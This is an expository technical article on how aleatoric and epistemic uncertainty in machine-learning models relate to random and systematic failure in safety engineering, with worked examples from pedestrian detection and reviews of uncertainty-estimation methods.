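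Machine learning researchers also disagree about which quantity "aleatoric" refers to. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) finds at least four uses in the literature: the uncertainty that would remain in a model's prediction after unlimited data, the randomness in the training data, the randomness in the evaluation data, and an estimate calculated from a model trained on limited data. These quantities can all differ. Because a model's predictions depend on its developers' assumptions as well as the data, even the uncertainty that remains after unlimited data need not match the variation on the road. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci) also concludes that popular definitions directly contradict each other. An engineer who reads that a detector's error is "80% aleatoric" therefore has to ask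 which definition was used to calculate the figure.

Some analysts consider such ambiguity harmless if it does not affect a decision. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in the United States mentions this view in a report on safety analysis, and tests whether the study's insights change when the analyst assigns uncertainties to the other category. The same test would often show a difference for failure categories. If the classifier's noise counts as random failure, 2.28% may be acceptable within a budget, but if it counts as systematic, the engineer should look for its cause and would find that three more readings almost remove it.

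Bensalem and colleagues remark that better data collection can lower the Bayes error. Developers would do this work at the start of the project and while preparing the data set, so it too resembles the development practices for systematic failures.

### A hidden pedestrian

Suppose some of a car's camera images show a strip of dark cloth behind a parked van. Half of these images contain a person, and the other half contain a coat on a railing. If *Y* is 1 for a person and 0 for a coat, its variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The car then gets a radar, which reports a person half the time. A person is present in 90% of the cases where the radar reports one and in 10% of the cases where it doesn't.

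Gruber and colleagues give the formula for the effect of a variable *Z* that the original model lacked:

Var(*Y* | *x*) = E[Var(*Y* | *x*, *Z*)] + E[(E[*Y* | *x*, *Z*] − E[*Y* | *x*])²]

Here E is the average over the values of *Z* that can occur with the image *x*. The first term is the variance that remains when the radar result is known, 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The second is the square of how far the radar result moves the prediction from 0.5, 0.4² = 0.16. They add up to the original 0.25. All of this variance is aleatoric for a designer limited to the camera, but Gruber and colleagues would count 0.16 of it as epistemic for a designer who could install the radar. With the radar, the lowest possible error rate on these images falls from 50% to 10%.

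More information can also increase the uncertainty in a particular case. A gap that looks empty in a camera image might contain a person 5% of the time, which gives a variance of 0.0475. If an unexpected radar signal raised the probability to 50%, the variance would rise to 0.25. An estimate from the camera alone would have understated the danger in that case, even though it was correct on average over all such images.

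An engineer can count missed pedestrians of this kind and compare the rate with a limit, as they would for a relay's failures. But an engineer who calls these misses random failures too early could overlook the option of adding a radar.

### When annotators disagree

Suppose ten people label a test picture of someone pushing a bicycle, and seven choose "pedestrian" while three choose "cyclist". If the tester picks one of these labels at random as the correct answer, even the best classifier will be wrong 30% of the time on this picture. Bensalem and colleagues treat this kind of disagreement between annotators as a source of Bayes error.

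Yet nothing random happened on the road. The labelling instructions may simply have lacked a rule for people pushing bicycles, and adding one would remove the disagreement. IEC 61508 counts human errors in safety requirements among systematic causes. If the classes are part of those requirements, a systematic cause has produced uncertainty that appears aleatoric in the model. But if the picture is too blurred to show whether there is a bicycle, the disagreement reflects a real ambiguity that no rule will settle.

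Gruber and colleagues treat the annotator's identity as another missing variable. Some annotators are more reliable than others, so labels may scatter more in some parts of a data set for reasons unrelated to the images. Ordinary training would probably ignore the annotator's identity even if the data included it, because it may not help predict the outcome.

The 30% may also not correspond to any failure. Bickford Smith and colleagues note that the reference used to evaluate a model can be imperfect, whether it comes from a human expert, a sensor or a computer program. If the car brakes equally for pedestrians and cyclists, the disagreement increases the measured error rate without affecting safety. An engineer who entered this rate in a failure budget would be counting disagreements as dangerous events.

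### Replaying a stored frame

Suppose the detector labelled the dark strip a coat, and a person then stepped out from behind the van. Engineers replay the stored frame 1,000 times, and the network gives the same wrong answer every time. They can therefore reproduce this failure at will, as they could a systematic failure. If a hardware fault had caused the original error, a replay on a working computer would have produced a different answer.

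The replay does not show whether the error was aleatoric or epistemic, since a network with fixed parameters repeats both. The difference appears when developers try to correct the error. Suppose 30% of the scenes that produce this image contain a person and 70% contain a coat. A network that outputs "coat" is wrong in 30% of them, and correcting it to output "person" raises the error rate to 70%. The correction replaces one kind of error with another, though it may still be safer, because missing a person is much worse than braking for a coat.

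Aravantinos and Schlicht demand that engineers fix every systematic failure once it appears, but here engineers can't do that without changing the inputs. The 30% describes all the scenes that look alike to the camera as a group, while each frame has one true answer and one output.

### Properties shared with random hardware failure

The examples suggest a partial match between aleatoric error and random hardware failure:

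| Property | Relay | Aleatoric error of a network with fixed parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Stable rate | Yes, under constant conditions during the steady part of its life | Yes, with the same inputs and operational profile |
| Unpredictable time of failure | Yes | Yes, because nobody knows when an ambiguous scene will occur |
| Different outcomes in identical trials | Yes, some relays in a batch break and others do not | No, the same frame always gives the same answer |
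| Independence between units | Often, apart from shared causes such as heat | No, all copies give the same answer to the same input |
| Wear | Yes | No |

An engineer needs the stable rate to calculate a probability of failure on demand. This rate comes from the operational profile, so a network's epistemic errors have one too, as does the program that fails only in heavy fog. But retraining cannot remove aleatoric errors, so the engineer can only count them, change the inputs or add another protection.

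The lack of independence matters most for redundancy. If two relays each fail on 2.28% of demands, independently of each other, both fail on about 0.05%. Two copies of the left-right classifier that receive the same reading always give the same answer, so the error on left objects stays at 2.28%. If each copy had its own sensor with independent noise, and the system answered "left" whenever either copy did, it would miss about 0.05% of left objects but misclassify about 4.5% of right objects.

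Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen warn that epistemic uncertainty can make random events depend on each other, and that an analyst who models it as aleatory may miss this dependence. For example, an analyst might treat an unknown offset shared by every sensor in a production batch as independent noise, and wrongly expect averaging to reduce it.

Like other software, a network does not wear out. Scratches on a camera lens may gradually make the images noisier, but that is hardware degradation.

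### Random hardware faults inside a network

Networks can also suffer random failures in the strict sense, because they run on physical chips. A high-energy particle can strike a chip and flip a bit. Engineers call this a transient hardware fault or soft error, because it corrupts a calculation without damaging the device.

*Investigating the impact of transient hardware faults* (Rahman, Laskar and Li, 2024) compares such faults with neural networks' ordinary errors. It extends experiments published in *Characterizing Deep Learning Neural Network Failures* (Laskar, Rahman and colleagues, 2022). The experiments covered 30 image classifiers: 12 for ImageNet (1,000 classes), 13 for CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and 5 for German traffic signs. The researchers first ran each model on 10,000 images without injecting faults. They then injected 3,000 random faults during runs on images that the model had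 classified correctly, and also tested images it had misclassified. Each fault-injection run contained one fault, which flipped a random bit in the output of a randomly chosen layer.

Depending on the model, between 96% and 99% of the injected faults left the ImageNet classification unchanged. The share was about the same whether the original answer was right or wrong (for ResNet50, it was 98.33% in both cases). The effect of a bit flip therefore hardly depended on whether the image was difficult for the model, unlike the network's own errors, which depend on the image.

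The researchers also checked how dangerous the wrong answers would be for a self-driving car. Mistaking a bus for a cab did not count as safety-critical, because the car would brake for either, but mistaking a bus for an albatross did. Among the answers that faults changed, on average 26% were safety-critical errors for ImageNet and 37% for CIFAR-100, which was 4.1 and 2.3 times the share among the networks' ordinary errors. Laskar and colleagues report faults that changed the answer from a man to a mushroom and from a baby to a snail, whereas ordinary errors tended to stay within similar categories. Errors caused by hardware faults were still more likely to be safety-critical than ordinary errors when Rahman and colleagues grouped the classes in two other ways.

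The models stored numbers in 32 bits, and flips in the high-order bits caused most of the safety-critical errors because they changed the numbers most. Faults in the first and last layers were also more dangerous than those in between.

The factor of four compares the share of wrong answers that are safety-critical, not how often wrong answers occur, so it does not mean that hardware faults cause more accidents. An ImageNet model with 75% accuracy, whose errors are safety-critical 7% of the time, makes a safety-critical error on about 1.8% of images. If a bit flip changes 2% of answers, and 26% of those changes are safety-critical, it causes a safety-critical error in about 0.5% of the runs in which a flip occurs, and very few runs contain a flip. Rahman and colleagues cite an ISO 26262 limit of 10 failures in time, or one failure in 100 million hours, for soft errors in the chip that runs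 a self-driving car's network. Delseny and colleagues' example detector fails 0.06 times per hour in a city, which is six million times that limit.

Rahman and colleagues' own classification also counts against matching aleatoric error with random failure. They contrast transient faults, which testers may not be able to reproduce, with a network's "intrinsic algorithmic inaccuracies", which are generally reproducible. Developers can address these inaccuracies by improving the model. The causes they list are poor image quality, unsuitable architectures and ineffective training, among others. An error caused by a blurred image therefore belongs with the reproducible errors, even though a better model may not be able to correct it.

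Researchers have since applied fault injection to large language models. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) injects bit flips into the instructions of graphics processors and records whether each fault has no effect, silently changes the output, or crashes the program. A change to a single token (a word or part of a word) counts as silent corruption, so this measure is much stricter than the test for safety-critical errors in image classifiers. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) traces how errors spread by injecting faults into several openly available models at different stages of producing an answer.

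*Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (2026) studies false or unfounded output caused by hardware faults rather than by the training data or the prompt. Such an error may disappear when the model runs again, which makes it hard to find. Rerunning the model is therefore a useful test if the network always gives the same answer to the same input, but less useful if it samples its output. A rerun can also miss a flipped bit in the stored parameters, because the computer keeps using the corrupted value until it reloads them. To detect that fault, engineers would need to replay the input on a second machine.

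## Does model ignorance correspond to systematic failure?

The proposed match also pairs epistemic uncertainty with systematic failure. Developers reduce epistemic uncertainty by retraining on more data or switching to a better model. Both are design changes, and engineers remove systematic failures by changing the design, so errors that come from a model's ignorance would be systematic failures.

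Much of this is right. The pedestrian detector's failure to recognise the stand-up scooter with a cabin is like a program's failure when it divides by zero. Both originate in development and recur with the same input. The detector fails because nobody collected images of such scooters. Developers can correct both errors, in the detector's case by adding examples and retraining.

But the argument covers only errors that ignorance has already caused. To use epistemic uncertainty as a sign of systematic failure, an engineer would also need systematic failures to come with high epistemic uncertainty and high epistemic uncertainty to lead to failures, and neither is generally true.

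### Systematic failures without epistemic uncertainty

Suppose the labelling instructions for the pedestrian detector exclude people sitting on a kerb from the class "pedestrian". Annotators follow the instructions, so every image of such a person has the label "no pedestrian". If *Y* is the true outcome and *L* the label, the network learns p(*L* | *x*) instead of p(*Y* | *x*). With more data, its estimate of p(*L* | *x*) improves and its epistemic uncertainty falls towards zero, although *L* is wrong for every seated person. The labels all agree, so they have no aleatoric uncertainty either, and developers do not see the scatter that disagreement between annotators would cause. Annotators label the test images by the same instructions, so the test counts every missed seated person as a correct answer.

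A wrong specification has a similar effect. If the specification requires detection within 40 metres but the car needs 60 metres to stop, the car would still hit people even if the detector worked perfectly within the stated range.

Faults can also enter after training, when programmers install the network in the car. Delseny and colleagues mention incorrect representation of the weights on the target computer, insufficient memory or processing power, and reduced arithmetic precision. Preprocessing bugs are also faults of this kind. If the car's software crops each image a few pixels too far to the left, the network may place a pedestrian on the wrong side of a lane marking. A severe bug might make the images so unfamiliar that the uncertainty estimate rises, but a small shift probably would not.

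All of these would count as systematic failures under IEC 61508, since each starts with a human error in the requirements, design or software. They can occur even when there is no doubt about which model best fits the training data.

### Shortcut features

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but doesn't reliably predict it elsewhere. If nearly everyone in the training images stands on a pavement, a network may learn to use the pavement as evidence of a person. It will do well on similar test images but may miss a person standing in the road.

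*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) describes this pattern in several image classifiers. They had high accuracy on the training and validation data, but consistently poor accuracy on the minority groups for which the shortcut did not work. When the shortcut was simple, such as the brightness of the background or the opacity of a watermark, the models relied on it almost exclusively.

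By the usual definition, an error caused by a shortcut is epistemic, because the network falls short of the ideal predictor and suitable data would improve it. But the network's estimated uncertainty may be low. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) explains why with an example in which the correct answer is "yes" whenever feature *a* is positive, and feature *b* usually has about the same value as *a*. A classifier might then learn to answer "yes" whenever *a* + *b* is positive. In an unusual case with *a* = 1 and *b* = −3, the sum is −2, well away from the boundary at zero, so the classifier confidently answers "no" when the correct answer is "yes".

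Active learning, a standard method of reducing epistemic uncertainty, would also leave the fault in place. Developers who use it save labelling effort by choosing new examples about which the model is uncertain, and because the estimate is low, they would not choose the case with *b* = −3.

However, a shortcut can sometimes show up as disagreement within an ensemble. In *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025) sorted handwritten digits into three classes and gave each class its own colour in 50%, 95% or 100% of the training images. They trained ensembles of three networks and tested them on uncoloured images of a kind absent from training. When the colour was a strong shortcut, the networks gave conflicting answers to most of the test images, each with almost full confidence. Without a shortcut, confidence and disagreement varied from image to image.

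Disagreement of this kind would alert an engineer, but it depends on the networks reacting differently once the shortcut is missing. In another version, a single coloured pixel marked the class in every training image, and the networks began to agree again later in training. Wimmer and colleagues point out that the networks may not disagree at all if they all learn the same shortcut. The ensemble's estimate of epistemic uncertainty would then be low even where every network is wrong.

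### Errors that independently trained models share

Several recent experiments have measured how often separately trained models make the same mistakes. In *Ten Architectures, One Error*, Faghih, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026) trained ten types of model, ranging from a random forest to a transformer, to identify land cover in a hyperspectral image of farmland with 204 wavelength bands per pixel. They tuned each model with the same effort, kept the training pixels apart from the 39,191 test pixels, and repeated the training with five random seeds.

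With one seed, all ten models misclassified the same 1,779 pixels. Of the 17,790 wrong answers on these pixels, 83% labelled class 8 as class 15, while 424 labelled class 15 as class 8. All ten models misclassified 1,156 of the pixels with every seed. Changing the seed or the architecture would not have corrected these errors, and an engineer comparing the models' answers would have seen agreement.

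Faghih and colleagues attribute the shared errors to ambiguity in the data, which would make them aleatoric, but some may have been epistemic. They also tested a simple classifier that gives each pixel the label of the training pixel with the most similar spectrum. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.82 when the training pixels came from separate areas and 0.93 when they came from all over the scene. Better coverage of the fields therefore helped without any new type of measurement, although the comparison does not show how many of the shared errors were epistemic.

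A study of skin images provides better evidence of ambiguity. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) trained five neural network architectures and found 823 images that all five misclassified. If errors had been unrelated to the image, they would have expected between zero and three such images. Six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years of experience, then examined 190 of the difficult images and 80 that all the networks had classified correctly. They correctly diagnosed 29.6% of the difficult images and 66.2% of the others.

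Wrong labels are unlikely to explain the errors. Cino and colleagues could trace the source of the labels for 254 of the difficult images, and tissue examination had confirmed 245 of those labels. Blurring explained some of the errors. The dermatologists' results suggest that many of the images contain too little information for a diagnosis, though they do not prove that a better network would fail too. A biopsy would provide the missing information, just as radar can help to detect a person hidden from a camera.

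Shared errors can also occur when the input is sufficient. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) compares 15 language models on multiple-choice questions. When models answered a question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was correct on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so most were evidently answerable, even if some of those answers may have been lucky guesses. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, so greater accuracy does not necessarily make models' mistakes more independent.

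Agreement between models does not reveal why they share an error, so an engineer still has to find out whether the input was ambiguous, the training data had a gap, or the models had all learned the same misleading pattern.

### Epistemic uncertainty without failure

The opposite case, ignorance without failure, is simpler. Someone who knows no Swahili may correctly guess that "kichwa" means "head" and still be as ignorant as before.

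Suppose the detector gives the correct class a probability of 60% on images of an unfamiliar kind of vehicle, and classifies about 600 of 1,000 such images correctly. All 1,000 predictions have high epistemic uncertainty, but only 400 are errors, and even those may not cause the car to fail. An engineer who recorded every uncertain prediction as a systematic failure would overcount failures. The 600 correct predictions still deserve attention, because a small change in the training data could make some of them wrong.

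### Bias, variance and noise

An older way of dividing errors in machine learning appears to contradict the pairing of epistemic uncertainty with systematic failure. It is based on what would happen if developers trained the same type of model many times, each time with a new data sample and a new random seed.

Take a network that estimates the distance to a pedestrian. For image *x*, let *f*(*x*) be the average true distance over all scenes that produce this image, and let *Y* be the distance in a particular scene. One training run yields the estimate *g*(*x*), and the average estimate over all possible runs is *m*(*x*). Then

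E[(*Y* − *g*(*x*))²] = (*m*(*x*) − *f*(*x*))² + E[(*g*(*x*) − *m*(*x*))²] + σ²

In words, the expected squared error equals squared bias plus variance plus noise. The noise σ² is the variance of *Y* for the given image. To derive the formula, write the error as

*Y* − *g*(*x*) = (*Y* − *f*(*x*)) + (*f*(*x*) − *m*(*x*)) + (*m*(*x*) − *g*(*x*))

and square it. The products of different terms average to zero, because the noise in a new scene is independent of the training run, and the deviations from *m*(*x*) cancel out over many runs.

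Suppose the true average distance is 20 metres, the average estimate is 22 metres, the estimates have a standard deviation of 1 metre between runs, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. The expected squared error is 4 + 1 + 0.25 = 5.25 square metres.

Delseny and colleagues pair bias with systematic error and variance with random error. They trace bias to wrong assumptions in the learning algorithm and variance to its sensitivity to small fluctuations in the training data. This matches how the terms are used in measurement, if each training run is treated as one reading of a scale. But Bensalem and colleagues split the error rate into estimation error, approximation error and Bayes error, and attribute the first two, which are reducible, to epistemic uncertainty. If epistemic uncertainty corresponded to systematic failure, variance would have to be systematic too.

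*Bias/Variance Is Not the Same as Approximation/Estimation* (Brown and Ali, 2024) shows that bias differs from approximation error and variance from estimation error. *Position* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) describes estimation bias, a part of bias that remains even when the architecture can represent the true relation. It comes from limited data and from regularisation, which keeps a network from following its training data too closely. Averaged over training runs, the estimation error contains both this bias and the variance, so replacing bias and variance with approximation and estimation error does not remove the contradiction.

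Physicists have a similar problem with terminology. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, call an uncertainty statistical if it shrinks as data accumulate and systematic if it does not. Under these definitions, variation between training runs is statistical and epistemic, while model bias is systematic and epistemic. Intrinsic detector noise is systematic and aleatoric, because more data would not reduce it. Haußmann and colleagues therefore warn against pairing statistical with aleatoric or systematic with epistemic. They do not use "systematic" in the IEC 61508 sense, but their classification shows how variance can be epistemic and still behave randomly.

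### Variation between training runs

The contradiction disappears because variance is random across training runs but fixed once a manufacturer deploys one trained model.

Suppose the pedestrian detector's test set has 10,000 images, each showing a clearly visible person, so there is no noise. The networks from all training runs miss the person in the same 100 images. In each of another 200 images, half of the networks miss the person, independently of the other images. Every network detects the person in the remaining 9,700. Each network then misses about 200 people, the usual 2%.

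Developers train network A with one seed and network B with another. On average, both networks miss the same 100 + 200 × ¼ = 150 people, and each misses about 50 others whom the other network detects. If *q* is the share of runs that miss a given person, the squared bias for that person's image is *q*² and the variance is *q*(1 − *q*). Their sum is *q*. Over the whole test, squared bias accounts for 150 of the expected misses and variance for 50.

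Before training, nobody can predict which of the 200 borderline images a network will get wrong. Once the manufacturer has chosen network A, it gets the same images wrong every time, in every car. Delseny and colleagues' pairing thus describes the training process. But a safety assessor has to approve a finished network, in which the effects of bias and variance are both systematic.

| Part of the error | Across training runs | In one deployed network | What can reduce it |
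|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | Stays the same | Fixed | Different model, training method or kind of data |
| Variance | Changes | Fixed | More data, or averaging several networks |
| Noise | Does not depend on the run | Outcomes vary between scenes that look identical | Better inputs |

If each car's network were trained separately, the errors due to variance would differ from car to car, somewhat as manufactured relays differ slightly, but each car would still repeat its own errors. Installing networks A and B together, and braking if either detects a person, would lower the miss rate only from 2% to 1.5%, much less than two independent channels would.

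Replacing network A with network B, a change of design, would remove about 50 errors and introduce about 50 new ones. Overall accuracy may barely change despite this exchange. Picard (2021), as cited in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026), found a gap of 0.5 percentage points between the best and worst of 50 seeds for an ImageNet classifier. Other properties can vary far more. The 2026 paper reports a gap of 83 points across 10 seeds in certified robustness, which concerns whether small changes to an input provably cannot alter the answer.

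Choosing the seed with the best test result may not help much. In work by Jordan (2023), cited in the same paper, seeds that did better on one set of test data did no better on average on a second set. Averaging is more promising, but its benefit depends on what varies between the models. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) studies predictions that change after retraining. Bagging, which trains models on resampled versions of the data and combines them, reduced these changes on all three train-test splits. Deep ensembles, whose members share the same data and differ only in training randomness, did not reduce them consistently.

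### Bias that looks like noise

Disagreement within an ensemble can reveal variance but not a bias that all its members share. Jiménez and colleagues tested this on artificial data with a known true curve and noise level. One region had almost no noise, but the curve was hard to learn there, and regularisation kept the networks from following it. The ensemble's epistemic estimate stayed low there, while its aleatoric estimate was much too high.

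This happens because a network that also learns the noise variance includes its own consistent error in that variance. For the pedestrian at 20 metres, a network that estimates 22 metres would learn a noise variance of 2² + 0.25 = 4.25 instead of 0.25. An engineer who matched aleatoric uncertainty with random failure would then enter 4.25 in the failure budget, although almost all of it comes from an error developers could correct.

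*Can we trust our models?* (2026), a reply to Jiménez and colleagues, proves that the spread of an epistemically calibrated model cannot encode bias, even though epistemic calibration is a stricter condition than ordinary calibration. The paper still argues that such a model's estimates can be trusted locally.

For safety-critical applications, Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds on reducible uncertainty and assessing bias separately, with held-out data or expert knowledge. Held-out data would reveal the 2-metre error in the distance estimate, but not the missing label for people sitting on a kerb if the same annotators had labelled that data. Somebody would have to review the annotators' instructions to find that error.

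## Methods that estimate the two uncertainties separately

A test on held-out images shows how often the pedestrian detector is wrong, but not whether noise or lack of knowledge caused each error. To sort errors by cause, engineers need to estimate both uncertainties for each input. Several methods produce these estimates, and most of those for classification use the same formula to separate the two.

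### A network that predicts its own noise

Take the network that estimates the distance to a pedestrian. Developers can give it a second output, so that it produces both a distance μ and a variance σ² for each image. They then train it to minimise

*L* = (*y* − μ)² / (2σ²) + ½ ln σ²

where *y* is the true distance. Apart from a constant, this is the negative logarithm of a normal distribution. A large variance reduces the penalty for a wrong distance but increases the second term. If the estimate is 3 metres off, *L* is 4.5 with σ = 1 and 1.6 with σ = 3. If it is only half a metre off, *L* is 0.13 with σ = 1 and 1.11 with σ = 3. The network therefore does best by predicting a large variance only for the kinds of image on which it tends to make large errors.

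*What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (2017) calls this effect learned loss attenuation, because noisy examples have less influence on training. The training images need no uncertainty labels, because the true distances are enough.

For a group of similar images, the loss is lowest when σ² equals the average squared error, whatever its cause. A consistent error of 2 metres can therefore be included in the noise estimate. A single network of this kind also doesn't show how much its predictions would differ from those of another equally good network.

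### Ensembles and dropout

An ensemble provides that comparison. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) describes an ensemble of separately trained networks, each of which outputs a full probability distribution. The training loss is a proper scoring rule, so a network gets the best average score by predicting the true probabilities. For each new input, developers average the networks' predictions and measure how much those predictions differ.

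For the distance network, the total variance is the average of the members' noise variances plus the variance of their distance estimates. Suppose three networks estimate 18, 20 and 22 metres, each with a noise variance of 0.25. The estimates have a variance of 2.67, which counts as epistemic, and the total variance is 2.92. Training takes a lot of compute, so ensembles rarely have more than ten members, as Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) note in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*.

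Dropout is an alternative that needs less computation. It switches off random parts of a network at each training step, and developers normally disable it after training. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) showed that training with dropout approximates Bayesian inference, which uses a probability distribution over possible models instead of a single best model. Developers can therefore leave dropout on, run the same image through the network many times, and treat the answers as an ensemble's.

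They need to train only one network, but each pass through it involves random choices, so the same input can produce different outputs. Engineers who replay a stored frame to investigate a missed pedestrian may get a different answer unless they also stored those choices.

### Networks that output evidence

Evidential methods need only one network and one pass. In *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (2018), the network outputs an amount of evidence *e*_k for each of *K* classes instead of a probability. The other quantities follow from it:

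α_k = *e*_k + 1, *S* = α_1 + … + α_K, *p*_k = α_k / *S*, *u* = *K* / *S*

The numbers α_k define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over the class probabilities. Researchers call this a second-order prediction. The distribution's average gives the class probabilities *p*_k, and *u* is the share of belief that the evidence leaves unassigned.

| Evidence for "pedestrian" | Evidence for "no pedestrian" | Probability of a pedestrian | *u* |
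|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 49 | 49 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| 98 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.02 |

An ordinary classifier could output 0.5 in both of the first two situations. *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022) interprets conflicting evidence (second row) as aleatoric uncertainty. It interprets a widely spread distribution, caused by too little evidence, as epistemic uncertainty.

The method's weakness is in its training. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) describes a loss with two parts. One measures how well the prediction fits the labels, and the other penalises the network for moving away from the uniform distribution it would output with no evidence. Developers choose the weight of the second part. They cannot use the labels to correct a wrong choice, because the labels show what each image contained but not how much evidence the network should have had.

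*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) cites a proof by Bengs and colleagues that minimising a loss gives a network no incentive to represent its second-order uncertainty faithfully. Evidential methods have also performed poorly in practice. *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) compared methods by rejecting each one's most uncertain ImageNet predictions and measuring accuracy on the rest. Both evidential methods did worse than an ordinary single network.

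### The entropy formula

For classification, the usual measure of uncertainty is entropy:

H(*p*) = −Σ_y *p*(*y*) log₂ *p*(*y*)

With two classes, it ranges from 0 bits for a certain prediction to 1 bit for a 50:50 prediction. Suppose an ensemble has *M* members, member *m* gives class *y* the probability *p*_m(*y*), and the average over the members is *p̄*(*y*). The total uncertainty is the entropy of this average. Writing *p̄*(*y*) outside the logarithm as an average over members gives

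H(*p̄*) = −(1/*M*) Σ_m Σ_y *p*_m(*y*) log₂ *p̄*(*y*)

The next step is to replace log₂ *p̄*(*y*) with log₂ *p*_m(*y*) − log₂ [*p*_m(*y*) / *p̄*(*y*)], which has the same value. The sum then splits in two:

H(*p̄*) = (1/*M*) Σ_m H(*p*_m) + (1/*M*) Σ_m Σ_y *p*_m(*y*) log₂ [*p*_m(*y*) / *p̄*(*y*)]

The first term is the average entropy of the members' predictions, which researchers read as aleatoric. *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that someone who knew which model was right would have no epistemic uncertainty left, so the entropy of that model's prediction would be purely aleatoric. Since nobody knows which model is right, the formula averages the entropy over all of them.

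The second term, the mutual information between the outcome and the choice of model, is the estimate of epistemic uncertainty. It measures how far the members' predictions differ from their average and is zero only when they all agree. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) calls this entropy-based approach arguably the most common in machine learning.

An ensemble of two members and two classes shows how the formula works. The probabilities in the table are for the class "pedestrian".

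| Member 1 | Member 2 | Total (bits) | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

If the image in the last row does contain a pedestrian, both members give 99% probability to the wrong class, yet the total uncertainty is only 0.08 bits and the epistemic part is zero. The error may well come from a gap in the training data, but the formula cannot detect a mistake that all members share.

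### Ignorance that looks like noise

In the first row of the table, both members give a probability of 0.5, and the formula counts all of the uncertainty as aleatoric. That is correct if the members have learned that such images show a person half the time. But they could also agree on 0.5 because neither has learned anything.

Wimmer and colleagues tested the formula against requirements that they think any measure of these uncertainties should meet. One is that epistemic uncertainty should be greatest when the learner knows nothing. They represent complete ignorance by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. The total is then 1 bit, and the average entropy is

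∫₀¹ H(θ) dθ = 1 / (2 ln 2) ≈ 0.72

which leaves only 0.28 bits for the epistemic part. The epistemic part reaches its maximum of 1 bit when one candidate model is certain of "yes" and the other is certain of "no". A learner in that position knows more, since it has ruled out every probability in between.

Another requirement is that epistemic uncertainty should not change when the range of plausible probabilities shifts without widening. Mutual information violates this requirement, since it is 0.04 bits for a range from 0.3 to 0.7 and 0.08 bits for a range from 0.45 to 0.85. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between models rather than ignorance.

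They also trained sets of ten models on between 1% and 100% of the available data. More data does not change the true noise, so they expected the aleatoric estimate to rise towards a constant value. In three of four experiments it instead started high and fell, which suggests that it included some epistemic uncertainty. In other experiments they reduced the images to as little as 3 × 3 pixels. Accuracy collapsed, but in most cases the epistemic estimate hardly changed. This result is weaker evidence against the formula, because such small images have lost most of their information and much of the added uncertainty is aleatoric.

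Young shows that the formula can also conflict with the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty. Suppose each label in region A is a separate coin toss, while a single hidden coin toss set all the labels in region B to the same value. All the training data come from A. The uncertainty about a label in B is 1 bit, and all of it is epistemic according to the formula, because someone who knew the result of the hidden toss would have none. Yet more data from A would not reduce this uncertainty, while a single label from B would remove it.

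"More data" in the definition of epistemic uncertainty therefore has to include data from new sources. Similarly, a million more street images would not help the pedestrian detector handle a stand-up scooter with a cabin if none of them showed such a scooter.

Young then tested ensembles on a version of this problem in which labels in B are only 90% reliable. The true epistemic uncertainty was 0.53 bits throughout, but the estimate from ensembles of eight small networks fell from 0.33 bits early in training to 0.0005 bits at the end. Training had led every member to predict 50%, the best answer for someone who does not know the hidden toss, and this agreement made the epistemic uncertainty look aleatoric.

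This happens when the training problem has a single best predictor that every member approaches. But when an ensemble is trained once on a fixed data set, its members may reach many different models that fit equally well. For linear models of this kind, Young proves that the members' disagreement depends on the size of the random starting weights. Doubling the spread of these weights quadruples the variance between members, although the developers' knowledge has not changed.

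*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* explains that such failures are possible because the aleatoric term is only an estimate from limited data. This estimate can be highly inaccurate even for very simple models that use exact Bayesian inference.

### How strongly the two estimates correlate

If the formula separated the uncertainties well, some images should have a high aleatoric and a low epistemic estimate, and others the reverse. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) tested this in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, a comparison of 19 methods, 12 of which produce both estimates. They measured the rank correlation between the two estimates, which is 1 if both put the images in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. It was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all 12 methods on ImageNet, and at least 0.93 for 11 of the 12 on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes.

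Some correlation is unavoidable, because ambiguous images are also underrepresented in ImageNet, so networks have learned less about them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. They also found a correlation of only 0.15 between the entropy of an ordinary network's prediction and the estimate from the Mahalanobis method, which measures how far an image's internal features are from those of the training images.

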